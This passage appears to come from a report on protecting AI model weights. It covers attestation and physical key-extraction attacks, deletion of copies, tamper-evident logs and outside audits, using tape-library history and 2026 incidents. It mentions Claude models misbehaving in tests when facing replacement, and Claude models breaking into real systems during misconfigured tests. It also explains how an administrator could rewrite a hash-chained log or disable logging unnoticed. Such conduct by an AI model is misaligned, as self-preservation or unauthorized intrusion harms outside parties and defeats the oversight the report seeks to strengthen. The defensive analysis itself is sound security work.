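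Updates make this harder. If the developer releases new serving software every week and never removes old versions from the approved list, the list will have 52 entries after a year. An attacker who finds a flaw in any of them can run that version on suitable hardware and receive the key. The developer has to remove old versions from the list promptly, even though this will shut out customers who have not yet updated.

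Attestation suits serving better than research because a serving program does one thing and changes only occasionally. Researchers may change their code several times a day, and every change produces a new measurement that someone has to approve. Reading all the code first would greatly slow research, but approving it unread would make the check worthless. As in the section on separating duties, the developer can instead approve one service that loads the weights and have researchers send it their requests.

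Even a flawless serving program sends answers to customers. An intruder who can get weights into those answers does not need the key, so attestation does not remove the need to limit outgoing data.

### Attacks on the chips

The broker's decision depends on a signing key inside the processor. Pogorelec notes that an attacker who extracts this key can produce valid signatures that look the same as the genuine chip's. OPAQUE acknowledges that researchers have documented physical attacks on such processors.

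In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments. For under $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. They used the recordings to recover signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, and showed that the stolen keys could also undermine the protection on NVIDIA GPUs. Intel and AMD do not consider these environments to be designed to stop such physical attacks.

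An attacker with a signing key could request a challenge, claim to be running the approved program and include their own transport key. The broker would check everything correctly, send the attacker the key to the weights and log the release as an ordinary one.

The need for physical access to the machine is a good defence of the approach when a developer or a cloud company controls the hardware. In a data centre with guards, cameras and a two-person rule, attaching a device to a server's memory is difficult and risky. Attestation would still stop remote intruders and most administrators, who far outnumber the people with the skill and access for a physical attack. But the defence is weak for the Weight Custody Manifest's main purpose, which is to protect weights on a customer's premises, because the party the developer wants to keep out owns the building.

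The developer can make such an attack harder by having the broker accept only the chips in the evaluator's server, identified from a list. The attacker would then have to extract the key from one of those chips, instead of buying any genuine processor second-hand and working on it at home. The developer would again be keeping an inventory of numbered objects in known places. Counting the chips would not reveal an attack, though, because the attacker can return the server to its rack afterwards, so inspectors would also need to look for signs of tampering.

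A developer who learns that someone has extracted a chip's key can revoke that chip and refuse it further releases, but by then the attacker may already have decrypted the weights.

### How far frontier developers had got by late 2026

The hardware is available to rent, and at least one frontier developer has applied it to models outside its own data centres. In 2025 Google announced that customers could run its Gemini models on their own premises, using NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and confidential computing to protect both the model and the customer's data. OPAQUE designed its standard for this situation, and in September 2026 the standard was still a preview for developers.

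No frontier developer appears to have reported what share of the machines serving its customers receive keys only after attestation, or whether its main models run that way at all. Siddique says confidential AI has so far protected "the customer from the model", and a service can keep customers' questions private without keeping its own administrators away from the weights. A developer that signs the European code can also decide that confidential computing is not yet "appropriate" for its largest models. A regulator deciding how much to rely on encryption should therefore ask for three figures: how many machines can obtain a key, how many of those must attest first, and how many people can change the list of approved programs.

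## Retiring and destroying copies

A register of copies or keys keeps growing unless someone closes entries. Tape centres closed entries every day because blank reels cost money and nobody needed most old payrolls. A developer that retires an AI model has less reason to close its entries, because storage is cheap and the developer may want the model again. Someone may therefore have to guard the weights for years after the last customer uses them.

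### How a tape's entry ended

When a job wrote a file to tape, the programmer or a rule of the centre gave the file an expiry date. Suppose the payroll master on volume 004417 expires on 30 June. The volume then goes back into use in four steps:

1. The tape management software compares the expiry date with the calendar and finds that the file has expired.
2. It marks 004417 as a scratch tape and prints it on the scratch list.
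3. The librarian takes the listed volumes from the racks and puts them with the other scratch tapes.
4. An operator mounts 004417 for a job that needs space, and the job writes over the old file.

The whole payroll is still on the tape until the fourth step, and some of it may remain even then. If the new file fills a tenth of the reel, the old data are still on the other nine tenths, and someone with a suitable utility program might read past the end of the new file.

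Releasing a tape is therefore different from erasing or destroying it:

| Action | What happens to the data | What happens to the volume | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | They stay until a job writes over them | It returns to use | Date of release |
| Erase | Staff remove them | It can usually return to use | Date, method and person |
| Destroy | They go with the volume | It no longer exists | Date, method, person and witness |

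The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides erasure further into *clearing* and *purging* in the July 2025 draft of its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which it finalized in September. Clearing, usually done by overwriting, protects data against someone who reads the device through its normal interface. Purging also protects it against laboratory recovery techniques. Degaussing, which wipes a tape with a strong magnetic field, can purge older magnetic media but does not reliably erase flash memory. Ordinary overwriting can also miss part of a flash drive, because a drive that offers its user 900 GB may contain 1,024 GB. The draft also advises against the old practice of overwriting a disk many times, in some cases 39, because the extra passes add very little protection.

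### Tax data on reused tapes

In the same 1997 review that counted the tax service's missing tapes, GAO found that staff had not overwritten tapes containing taxpayer data before reusing them. The public version does not give the number of tapes or sites, so the problem may have been widespread or confined to one computer room.

GAO also found that people who developed and tested systems could use utility programs to read taxpayer data on tapes. The service had software to detect employees looking up taxpayers without a reason, but it did not monitor those programs. A tester who asked for a scratch tape could therefore have received one with a file of tax records still on it. The charge-out would have been in order, and the tape would have been in its place at the next count.

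### Ten disks at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory lost track of ten disks marked as classified in December 2003, seven months before it searched for two disks that had never existed. Officials said staff might have destroyed the ten disks as intended but not logged it properly. The University of California, which ran the laboratory, stopped work with classified disks for retraining, which a spokesman expected to take about two weeks. According to the Los Angeles Times article *10 Missing Disks Prompt Los Alamos to Halt Some Work*, the laboratory did not believe that the first two of the ten contained weapons data and thought the others held budget and personnel information.

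Even if the officials were right that nobody could ever read those disks again, the laboratory had to treat them as a possible security breach. Without a record of its destruction, a shredded disk looks the same in an inventory as a stolen one. The missing entry is hard to add later because the fragments may not include a readable serial number, so staff have to write the number down before they destroy the disk.

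### The Apollo 11 tapes

In July 1969 three tracking stations recorded the first moonwalk on one-inch tapes, as a backup in case the live relay failed. The pictures on these tapes were sharper than the ones on television, because converting the camera's signal to a broadcast format degraded it. Decades later, retired engineers and enthusiasts searched for the tapes, hoping to produce better video. NASA's *The Apollo 11 Telemetry Data Recordings* describes their unsuccessful search.

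The stations had sent the tapes to NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Staff there established that the Apollo programme no longer needed the data and moved the tapes to a federal records centre in Maryland. One batch of Apollo-era tapes at the records centre had filled 2,614 containers, of which two remained. NASA had permanently withdrawn most of the others in the 1970s. The charge cards gave dates and box numbers, but often had "NASA Goddard" instead of a person's name. Goddard's paperwork described many deposits only as "magnetic tapes". A former manager remembered detailed logbooks that listed every tape, but did not know what had happened to them.

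The evidence that Goddard erased the tapes is circumstantial. A former division chief recalled telling staff to strip the identification from tapes due for recycling and then degauss them. In 1981 Goddard withdrew 25,443 boxes of tape from the records centre. That May, one of its sections reported that it had to buy 164,220 reels over eight months to supply several NASA centres. Richard Nafzger, the engineer who led the search, concluded that Goddard had erased and reused about 45 moonwalk tapes, though he said he had found no "smoking gun". The report's final conclusion is that Goddard either reused the tapes or disposed of them because storage was expensive. NASA later called erasure and reuse the most likely explanation, in a statement quoted in *NASA Addresses Controversy Over 'Lost Tapes' of Apollo 11 Moonwalk*.

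The division chief said his staff would never have destroyed data without approval from the Johnson Space Center, which controlled the Apollo data, but nobody could remember who would have given that approval. NASA concluded that Goddard had followed all its procedures in storing the tapes. If so, the procedures were poor, because a person approving a withdrawal of "magnetic tapes" in 1981 could not have known that 45 of them held something unique. In Goddard's defence, the broadcast version survived elsewhere, and in 1981 nobody had the technology to get much better video out of the originals.

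### One record against two mistakes

The tax service failed to remove data from tapes when it should have, and NASA apparently removed data that it later spent years trying to find. A centre that tries to prevent one of these mistakes can easily cause the other. Releasing every tape automatically on its expiry date will sometimes lose a file that someone still needs, but if a manager has to approve each release, busy managers will leave expired data on the racks for years.

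The record can guard against both if each entry has an expiry date, after which someone must act, and a field for holds. A hold is an instruction not to erase the volume, with a reason and the name of the person who placed it. On the expiry date, the software would release the volume if it had no holds, and otherwise prompt the person named in each hold to renew or lift it. The entry also has to describe the contents well enough for a stranger to judge them, which the description "magnetic tapes" did not.

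When a library destroys a tape volume, it should keep the catalogue entry and mark the volume as destroyed. If a clerk deletes the entry, an investigator has no way to tell whether the volume ever existed. Someone other than the librarian should also witness the record, in case the librarian stole the volume.

### What must go before a model is gone

A developer can stop offering a model without deleting anything. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but continued to offer it to software developers, as *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains. Microsoft separately retired standard deployments of two GPT-4o versions on its Azure cloud on 31 March. Requests to a retired deployment return errors,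 but those errors are not evidence that anyone has deleted the weights.

Deleting a model takes much more work. The developer in the earlier example has seven registered copies, and would need to find all of the following:

| What to delete | In the example | How the developer could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Master and backups | Copies 01 to 03 | Copy 03 is on disconnected drives in a safe |
| Converted versions | Copies 04 to 06, stored as 8-bit numbers | A search for the master's hash does not find them |
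| Partners' copies | Copy 07, and any backups the cloud company made | The developer cannot search the partners' storage |
| Checkpoints | Perhaps 40, saved during training | They belong to the training team, and the registry may not list them |
| Variants | Fine-tuned and "helpful-only" versions | They have other names and hashes |
| Copies on serving machines | Disks in three cloud regions | A machine may be away for repair |
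| Unregistered copies | An engineer's test copy on a research server | No entry exists |

The seven registered copies take up 9.5 TB, while 40 checkpoints of 2 TB each would take up 80 TB. Checkpoints from the last days of training may be almost as capable as the finished model, so a developer that deletes the seven copies but forgets the checkpoints achieves little.

The Apollo search shows how an unregistered copy could outlast an official erasure. A retired employee of an Australian tracking station had kept a tape in his garage for 36 years, believing it was a copy of the moonwalk recording. When engineers played it, they found simulation data from 1967, apparently because he had picked up the wrong reel. If he had picked up the right one, his copy would have survived whatever Goddard did to the originals.

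### Deletion by destroying the key

If the developer has encrypted a copy, it can delete the copy by destroying the key. NIST calls this *cryptographic erase*. The encrypted file stays where it is, but nobody can turn it back into weights. Destroying the key usually takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting a 2 TB file can take more than an hour. The developer could delete copy 03 this way without opening the safe.

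Destroying the key is the only method that can disable a copy the developer cannot find. An encrypted file stolen last year becomes useless unless the thief already has the key.

All of this works only if the developer encrypted the weights before storing them and destroys every copy of the key. NIST's draft advises against relying on the method if sensitive data were on the device before someone turned on encryption, or if nobody knows whether they were. It also warns about backup keys outside the device. The developer needs such backups, so it must check its register of keys for every module that holds the key before it can claim to have deleted anything. In the final guidelines, NIST (2025) added advice on when organizations may rely on keys they manage outside the storage device.

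This kind of deletion does not affect readable copies made earlier. The encryption also has to stay unbroken for as long as the weights are worth stealing, since the encrypted files may sit on discarded drives for decades.

Because the method is so fast, an administrator who meant to delete one old checkpoint could destroy the keys to a current model before anyone noticed. A developer can reduce this risk by suspending a key for 30 days before destroying it and requiring a second person to approve the final step. This makes deletion slower, but few deletions are urgent once nobody can use the key.

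### Proving that someone else has deleted a copy

Suppose the evaluator's loan of copy 07 ends and the evaluator reports that it has deleted the weights. The developer can test this by sending a random number and asking for the hash of that number and the weight file together, which nobody can compute without the file. A correct answer proves that the evaluator still has the weights, but an evaluator that kept them could deliberately give a wrong answer or none. An inspector who finds the evaluator's server empty can't be sure the weights are gone either, because there may be a copy on a drive in another room.

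A certificate of destruction cannot settle the question either, because it covers only the devices listed on it, and the evaluator may have copied the weights to another. It records a named person's statement that a particular device went through a particular process on a particular day. An auditor can still compare the serial numbers on the certificate with those of the drives that held the copy, and can check that the method suits the device. Degaussing, for example, does not erase a flash drive. The developer also knows whom to ask if the model later surfaces.

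Deletion is harder to certify in cloud storage because the customer never sees the disks. NIST's draft notes that customers usually cannot reach the physical media to erase them, and that destroying the encryption key may be the only workable option. A cloud company could honestly confirm that it had deleted a file while an older backup still contained it.

The developer's best protection is to arrange the loan so that it needs less proof at the end. If the evaluator received only encrypted weights, and the developer released the key only to an approved program in protected memory, the developer can close the entry mostly by its own actions:

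| Date | Event | Status of copy 07 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | The loan ends, and the key service refuses to renew permission | Key suspended |
| 4 May | The evaluator erases its disks and signs a certificate listing their serial numbers | Erasure certified |
| 6 May | The head of security and a second approver check for holds and find none | Destruction approved |
| 5 June | The custodian destroys every copy of the key in front of a witness | Closed |

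If the evaluator left one encrypted disk out of the certificate, that disk would be unreadable from 5 June. The remaining doubt is whether someone extracted readable weights during the loan, which nothing the evaluator signs in May can settle.

### When the European duties end

The EU's code of practice gives developers that sign it a legal reason to care about deletion. Under Commitment 6 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must maintain its security measures for a model until the weights are available for public download or it has securely deleted them. Retiring the model does not end this obligation. A forgotten backup of a model that no customer has used for three years is under the same security commitment as the model was when it was new.

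This rule is sensible because a thief can run a retired model as easily as a current one. But the commitment does not specify what evidence would establish secure deletion. A regulator could reasonably ask for the closed register entries, the certificates from partners and the results of a storage scan run after deletion.

The wording on public release also does not specify who must release the weights for the developer's duties to end, so a developer could argue that they ended when a thief posted the weights online. That argument is fair for the posted version, since guarding the remaining copies would protect nothing, but it should not extend to checkpoints and variants that the thief did not post.

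The Code's exemption for weaker models will probably end the commitment for many old models as better open models are released. The developer could then stop guarding their weights without deleting them.

### Promises to keep retired models

At least one developer, Anthropic, has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). The promise also covers models that it uses significantly inside the company from then on. It does not obviously cover checkpoints or small research variants, which Anthropic could still delete.

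Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers can learn from old ones. In tests, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that handling retirement differently will reduce this risk. Models might also have morally relevant preferences about their own retirement, which Anthropic called the most speculative reason.

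Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) adds an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete. It also says the company will try to preserve the weights even if Anthropic ceases to exist. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi welcomed the original promise as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

Anthropic described preservation as a low-cost step. Storage is cheap, but guarding the weights costs more. If a preserved model has a 1 percent chance of theft each year, the chance over 30 years is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26 percent, though most models will be worth much less to a thief by then. If the company closed, a successor would also have to take over the weights. The constitution does not name one, so preserving those copies after a closure is only a hope until somebody accepts the job.

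A developer can keep its promise with far fewer copies than it needed while the model was in service. Two or three encrypted copies on disconnected drives would be enough, and the developer could delete the cloud copies, the partners' copies and most checkpoints. It should keep the full-precision master, because keeping only the smaller 8-bit version would repeat NASA's mistake of keeping the converted broadcast and losing the better original.

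The developer also has to keep whatever it needs to run the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again, which requires working software and keys as well as weights. When the Apollo search began, NASA had one machine left that could play the tapes, and Goddard was months away from closing the laboratory that housed it. A developer can check that it is still able to run each preserved model by loading the model once a year, asking it a fixed set of questions, and comparing its answers with those on file. The test would also reveal a lost key while the developer could still restore it from a backup.

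## Trusting the log and auditing its keepers

After a custodian destroys the key to a copy of the weights, the only trace may be an entry in a register, and anyone who reads it later has to trust the person who wrote it. A tape librarian with full control of the catalogue could steal a reel without the records showing it, and an administrator who controls a developer's logs could steal a copy of the weights in the same way. Someone else therefore has to check the record keeper, and what they can find depends on which logs the developer keeps.

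### Moves, reads and approvals

People use "access log" for three different records:

- A *log of moves* has an entry for each time a registered copy changes place or status. An auditor can use it to establish where copy 07 is and how it got there.
- A *log of reads* shows which account or program opened a weight file, and when. The auditor can use it to list everyone who had an opportunity to copy the weights.
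- A *log of approvals* shows who agreed to an action before it happened, and so whether a move or a read was allowed.

The table applies them to events from the earlier example of a developer with seven registered copies.

| Event | Moves | Reads | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer lends copy 07 to an evaluator | Entry | Entry | Entry |
| An engineer copies the master to a research server without asking | None | Entry | None |
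| An administrator exports a copy and approves it from a false colleague's account | Entry | Entry | Entry |
| An intruder copies the weights from a running machine's memory | None | None | None |

Matching reads with approvals exposes the engineer's copy but not the administrator's export. To catch the export, an auditor would also need a log of account changes, which would show that someone created an approver account shortly before the export and deleted it soon after. For the copy taken from memory, the best remaining evidence is a record of data leaving the network. For encrypted copies, the auditor can also check the releases recorded in the key register.

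Different teams should keep these logs. If the storage team controls the log of reads and the security team controls the log of approvals, a person who wants to hide a theft has to alter both.

### Linking each entry to the one before

Clark and Wilson's rules for business computing call for a log that nobody can overwrite, but in practice some administrator usually can. With a tamper-evident log, the administrator can still change an entry, but an auditor can see that somebody did. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so for entry *n*

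hash(*n*) = H(text of entry *n*, hash(*n* − 1)),

where H is the hash function. Here are three entries from a log of reads, with invented hashes of four characters.

| Entry | Text | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 March: transfer program reads copy 01 | 0000 | 3be2 |
| 2 | 20 March: engineer's account reads copy 01 | 3be2 | 91d7 |
| 3 | 25 March: backup program reads copy 01 | 91d7 | c60a |

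Suppose an administrator changes entry 2 to show that the backup program read the file, in order to protect the engineer. The hash of entry 2 becomes, say, 5f18, but entry 3 still contains 91d7. An auditor who recomputes the hashes finds the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would also create a mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 3be2.

A careful administrator would then repair the chain by writing 5f18 into entry 3. This changes the hash of entry 3 from c60a to, say, e274, and makes the log consistent again. The auditor can detect this only if someone outside the administrator's control has kept the old value, c60a. The developer should therefore send its latest hash to an outside party at short intervals. The recipient learns practically nothing about the entries, because nobody can turn a hash back into the text. If the developer sends the hash only at midnight,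 the administrator can rewrite that day's entries until then.

The chain also can't restore what the administrator changed. An auditor would know that someone had altered the log but would need a second copy to read the original entry.

A more serious limit is that the chain covers only events that reached the log. If the administrator had switched off logging before the engineer read the file, there would be no entry 2 and no mismatch. The developer can detect a complete stoppage by having the logging program write an entry every minute, so that a ten-minute gap is obvious. However, that would not reveal a program that skips only one account's reads.

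To test for missing entries, an auditor can arrange harmless reads without telling the people who run the log, then check whether each one appears. If 300 reads all appear, that is good evidence, as with a sample of 300 tapes, that the log misses fewer than 1 percent of similar reads. But reads by ordinary accounts would not reveal that someone had quietly exempted another account from logging.

### The tax service's browsing monitor

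Even a complete log is useless if nobody can review it. The IRS, the US tax agency, had this problem when it tried to detect browsing, its term for employees looking up taxpayers' records without a work reason. Its monitoring system, the Electronic Audit Research Log (EARL), searched for signs of browsing on the main system that employees used to view and adjust taxpayers' accounts.

GAO's 1997 review of the tax service's computer security found two weaknesses in EARL. EARL monitored only that one system, although employees could also view or change taxpayer data on at least three others. It also could not separate browsing from legitimate work very well, and it flagged so many possible incidents that finding the real ones by hand was slow and difficult.

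Facilities also handled alerts differently. Analysts at one facility referred every suspected case to the internal security unit, while analysts at another sent some to the labour relations unit. In fiscal 1995, 77 percent of browsing cases at one facility ended in counselling, and none did at another. Neither unit's case records showed how many accounts an employee had opened, so a single look at a relative's file could appear the same as months of snooping.

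The number of cases the IRS closed ranged from 521 in fiscal 1991 to 869 in fiscal 1995. Nobody can tell from these figures whether browsing had become more common or the agency had become better at catching it. GAO concluded that the IRS had no analytical basis for estimating the extent of the problem. A developer's count of security alerts would be just as hard to interpret, since a low count may mean few attempts or a monitor that misses most of them.

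### Reviewing alerts at AI developers

The number of false alarms a monitor produces depends largely on how many events it covers. If a program flags 2 percent of harmless events and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert, every 1,000 harmless events produce 20 false alarms and 200 minutes of review.

| What the program monitors | Harmless events | Alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads of stored weights in three cloud regions | 3,720 a month | About 74 a month | 12 hours a month |
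| Every command on the research servers | 1 million a day | 20,000 a day | 3,333 hours a day |

One person could review the reads in two days a month, but reviewing the commands would take more than 400 people working full time. A developer can therefore examine every unexplained read of its weights. If it monitors more broadly, it has to ignore most alerts or have software review them.

In 2026 Anthropic learned that its Claude models had broken into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the search for further cases. Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did during a test, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access.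 Staff discovered that set in August while gathering files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and found a fourth incident in it.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. A person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review the flagged transcripts at a minute each.

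AI review can evidently clear the kind of backlog that overwhelmed EARL's reviewers, but it didn't solve the problem of coverage, which caused the first search to fail. Finding all four known incidents is only modest evidence that the second search was thorough. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16, and the unknown incidents may be harder to spot than the known ones. The reviewer also came from the same family as the models under review, so they may share blind spots.

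These transcripts record what models did in tests and training, not who opened the weight files. No frontier developer appears to have published comparable figures for alerts about its weights, such as how many it gets, how many a person reads and how long that takes.

### Two incidents in October 2026

Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Staff had found the device on 30 September, concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The room had no camera at the time, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed the engineer nearby about six times in September without permission to use the room. OpenAI then added a camera, which the FBI says recorded the engineer checking behind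 the television.

OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Later that month Cathedral, a security startup, disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours while testing them under a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed the access but said Cathedral never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software,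 according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*.

Both companies' statements may well be true. These records would support them:

| Record | For OpenAI's statement | For Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Whether the engineer's accounts could open weight files | Whether anything in the business systems could connect to weight storage |
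| Log of reads | Every weight file those accounts opened | Every read of the weights from the start of the intrusion until staff had replaced any exposed passwords |
| Outgoing traffic | Large transfers from the engineer's machines | Large transfers from weight storage |
| Someone else's record | Whatever the FBI finds on the engineer's devices | Cathedral's log of its agents' actions, and the software vendors' logs |

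OpenAI's wording is more cautious, but a company that kept no log of reads could also truthfully report no indications of theft. Outsiders don't know how much OpenAI logs, so they can't tell how reassuring its statement is. Anthropic's denial is firmer, so it needs better evidence. The best evidence would be proof that the business systems have no connection to the weights and contain no passwords that give access to them, because Anthropic would then not have to account for every action the agents took.

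Outsiders can see very little of this. The complaint against the engineer describes camera footage and internal-tool searches for meeting rooms, neither of which would show whether anyone opened a weight file. The Washington Post obtained a draft of Cathedral's report on Anthropic and showed it to Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition. Stamos thought the problems were significant and Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Anthropic also informed federal officials. But an intruder's report can't establish what happened in systems the intruder did not enter.

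The two companies also disagree about what Cathedral did. Anthropic says Cathedral did not disclose all its activity, while Cathedral says it minimized its access to data. An independent reviewer could resolve much of this by comparing their logs. Actions that appear only in Anthropic's log would support its complaint, while any that appear only in Cathedral's would reveal a gap in Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic says that monitoring flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

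### What the law asks outsiders to check

Appendix 4.5 of the European Commission's Code of Practice covers evidence that a developer's security works. It calls for frequent break-in attempts by testers, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses in public-facing systems, and a secure way for outsiders to report problems. Developers should also install intrusion detection on all networks and devices and have a security team monitor the alerts and respond to breaches. Cathedral's test is an example of how a reward programme can find something the company's own staff missed. But a tester looking for a way in has no duty to check the registry of copies.

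The appendix calls for independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and then "as appropriate". The developer decides whether its own expertise is adequate, and a company confident enough to neglect its logs may also be confident in its experts. The Code is much stricter about testing what models can do. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators for these tests unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. The same rule could reasonably apply to weight security, because a company's internal experts often report to the managers whose records they check.

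The Code also notes that evidence about incidents "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented", but none of the measures in its security appendix protects logs against alteration. Adding a tamper-evident log would take little effort.

American states have begun to regulate the same subject. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer or modification. The framework must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require them to hire any. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. Signatories of the European code must report the theft itself within five days.

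New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act takes effect on the same day. According to Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, and it requires large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against theft of, tampering with and unauthorized access to their weights. This goes further than California's requirement that developers describe their safeguards. Its practical effect will depend on what evidence Illinois accepts, since a developer can describe a safeguard accurately without knowing whether it works.

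### What METR learned from unpublished evidence

METR's work with Anthropic shows how much a reviewer's opinion can depend on records the public can't see. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing, among other things, that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the internal version of the report.

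The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review is weak evidence about who holds the weights, too weak to cite as an audit of them. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the section METR reviewed covers "Model weight security" in less than a page of an appendix on monitoring. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's report, without the wider access the company has since offered. Their main conclusions concern misaligned models and how well Anthropic would notice them.

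METR's later work was broader but harder for the public to check. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. But METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

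The public and private versions again differed noticeably. Anthropic's public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that exceeding two "seems plausible". Neither version was false, but a regulator with a threshold at two would have wanted to read the private one.

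An auditor of weights should have at least the right METR has to disclose redactions. If the report shows that the number of unexplained copies was redacted, readers will still know to ask about it.

Whether METR is independent enough is a separate dispute. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving an outside team such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. The essay also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

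The access problem is the most damaging for an audit of weights, because a developer with something to hide could end the audit. A fixed-term contract would help, as would a duty to tell the regulator when access ends early. A reviewer with no formal power can still be useful. Anthropic found its missing transcripts, and through them a fourth incident, because it was preparing files for METR.

### Could an audit help a thief?

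A developer might object that a detailed registry would help a thief, because it lists every copy of the weights, where each is kept and who is responsible for it. The log of approvals also shows whom to bribe or impersonate. Sharing these records with an auditor gives the thief a second organization to attack, probably one with a much smaller security budget.

METR's own experience shows this is a real concern. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that it considered near-misses. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. They used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake.

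The key had leaked from a researcher's personal cloud server. The Stack reports that METR failed to notice the extra use partly because its access was free and partly because its staff were used to spurious error messages. As with EARL, too many false alarms had made a real one easy to ignore. METR believes the attackers in both incidents saw no sensitive information, and it has since spent more on security.

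METR (2026) describes precautions for protecting developers' secrets, such as restricting most services to approved devices and letting each researcher view transcripts only from models that researcher may use. Such precautions reduce the risk, but it is safest for the auditor to hold nothing worth stealing.

Most of an audit can be done without a copy of the weights or a key. The auditor can keep the latest hash of the developer's log, which is useless to a thief, and read the log itself on the developer's premises. While there, the auditor can also draw samples from the registry and from storage, trace reads to approvals, and compare the results with the cloud company's records. The auditor leaves with counts and a list of problems, which can identify locations by codes that only the developer can interpret.

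GAO likewise issued a restricted report on the tax service in January 1997 and a public one in April. The public version left out the names of the facilities, the total number of weaknesses and the details of the most serious ones, but it still disclosed to Congress and the public that about 6,400 tapes and other storage units were missing.

The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the full registry off the auditor's computers and out of published reports, but not to go without a registry or an auditor. An insider planning a theft may already know where the copies are, and an outsider who has broken in can search for large files. Without a registry, the developer would have more trouble than either of them finding out what was missing.
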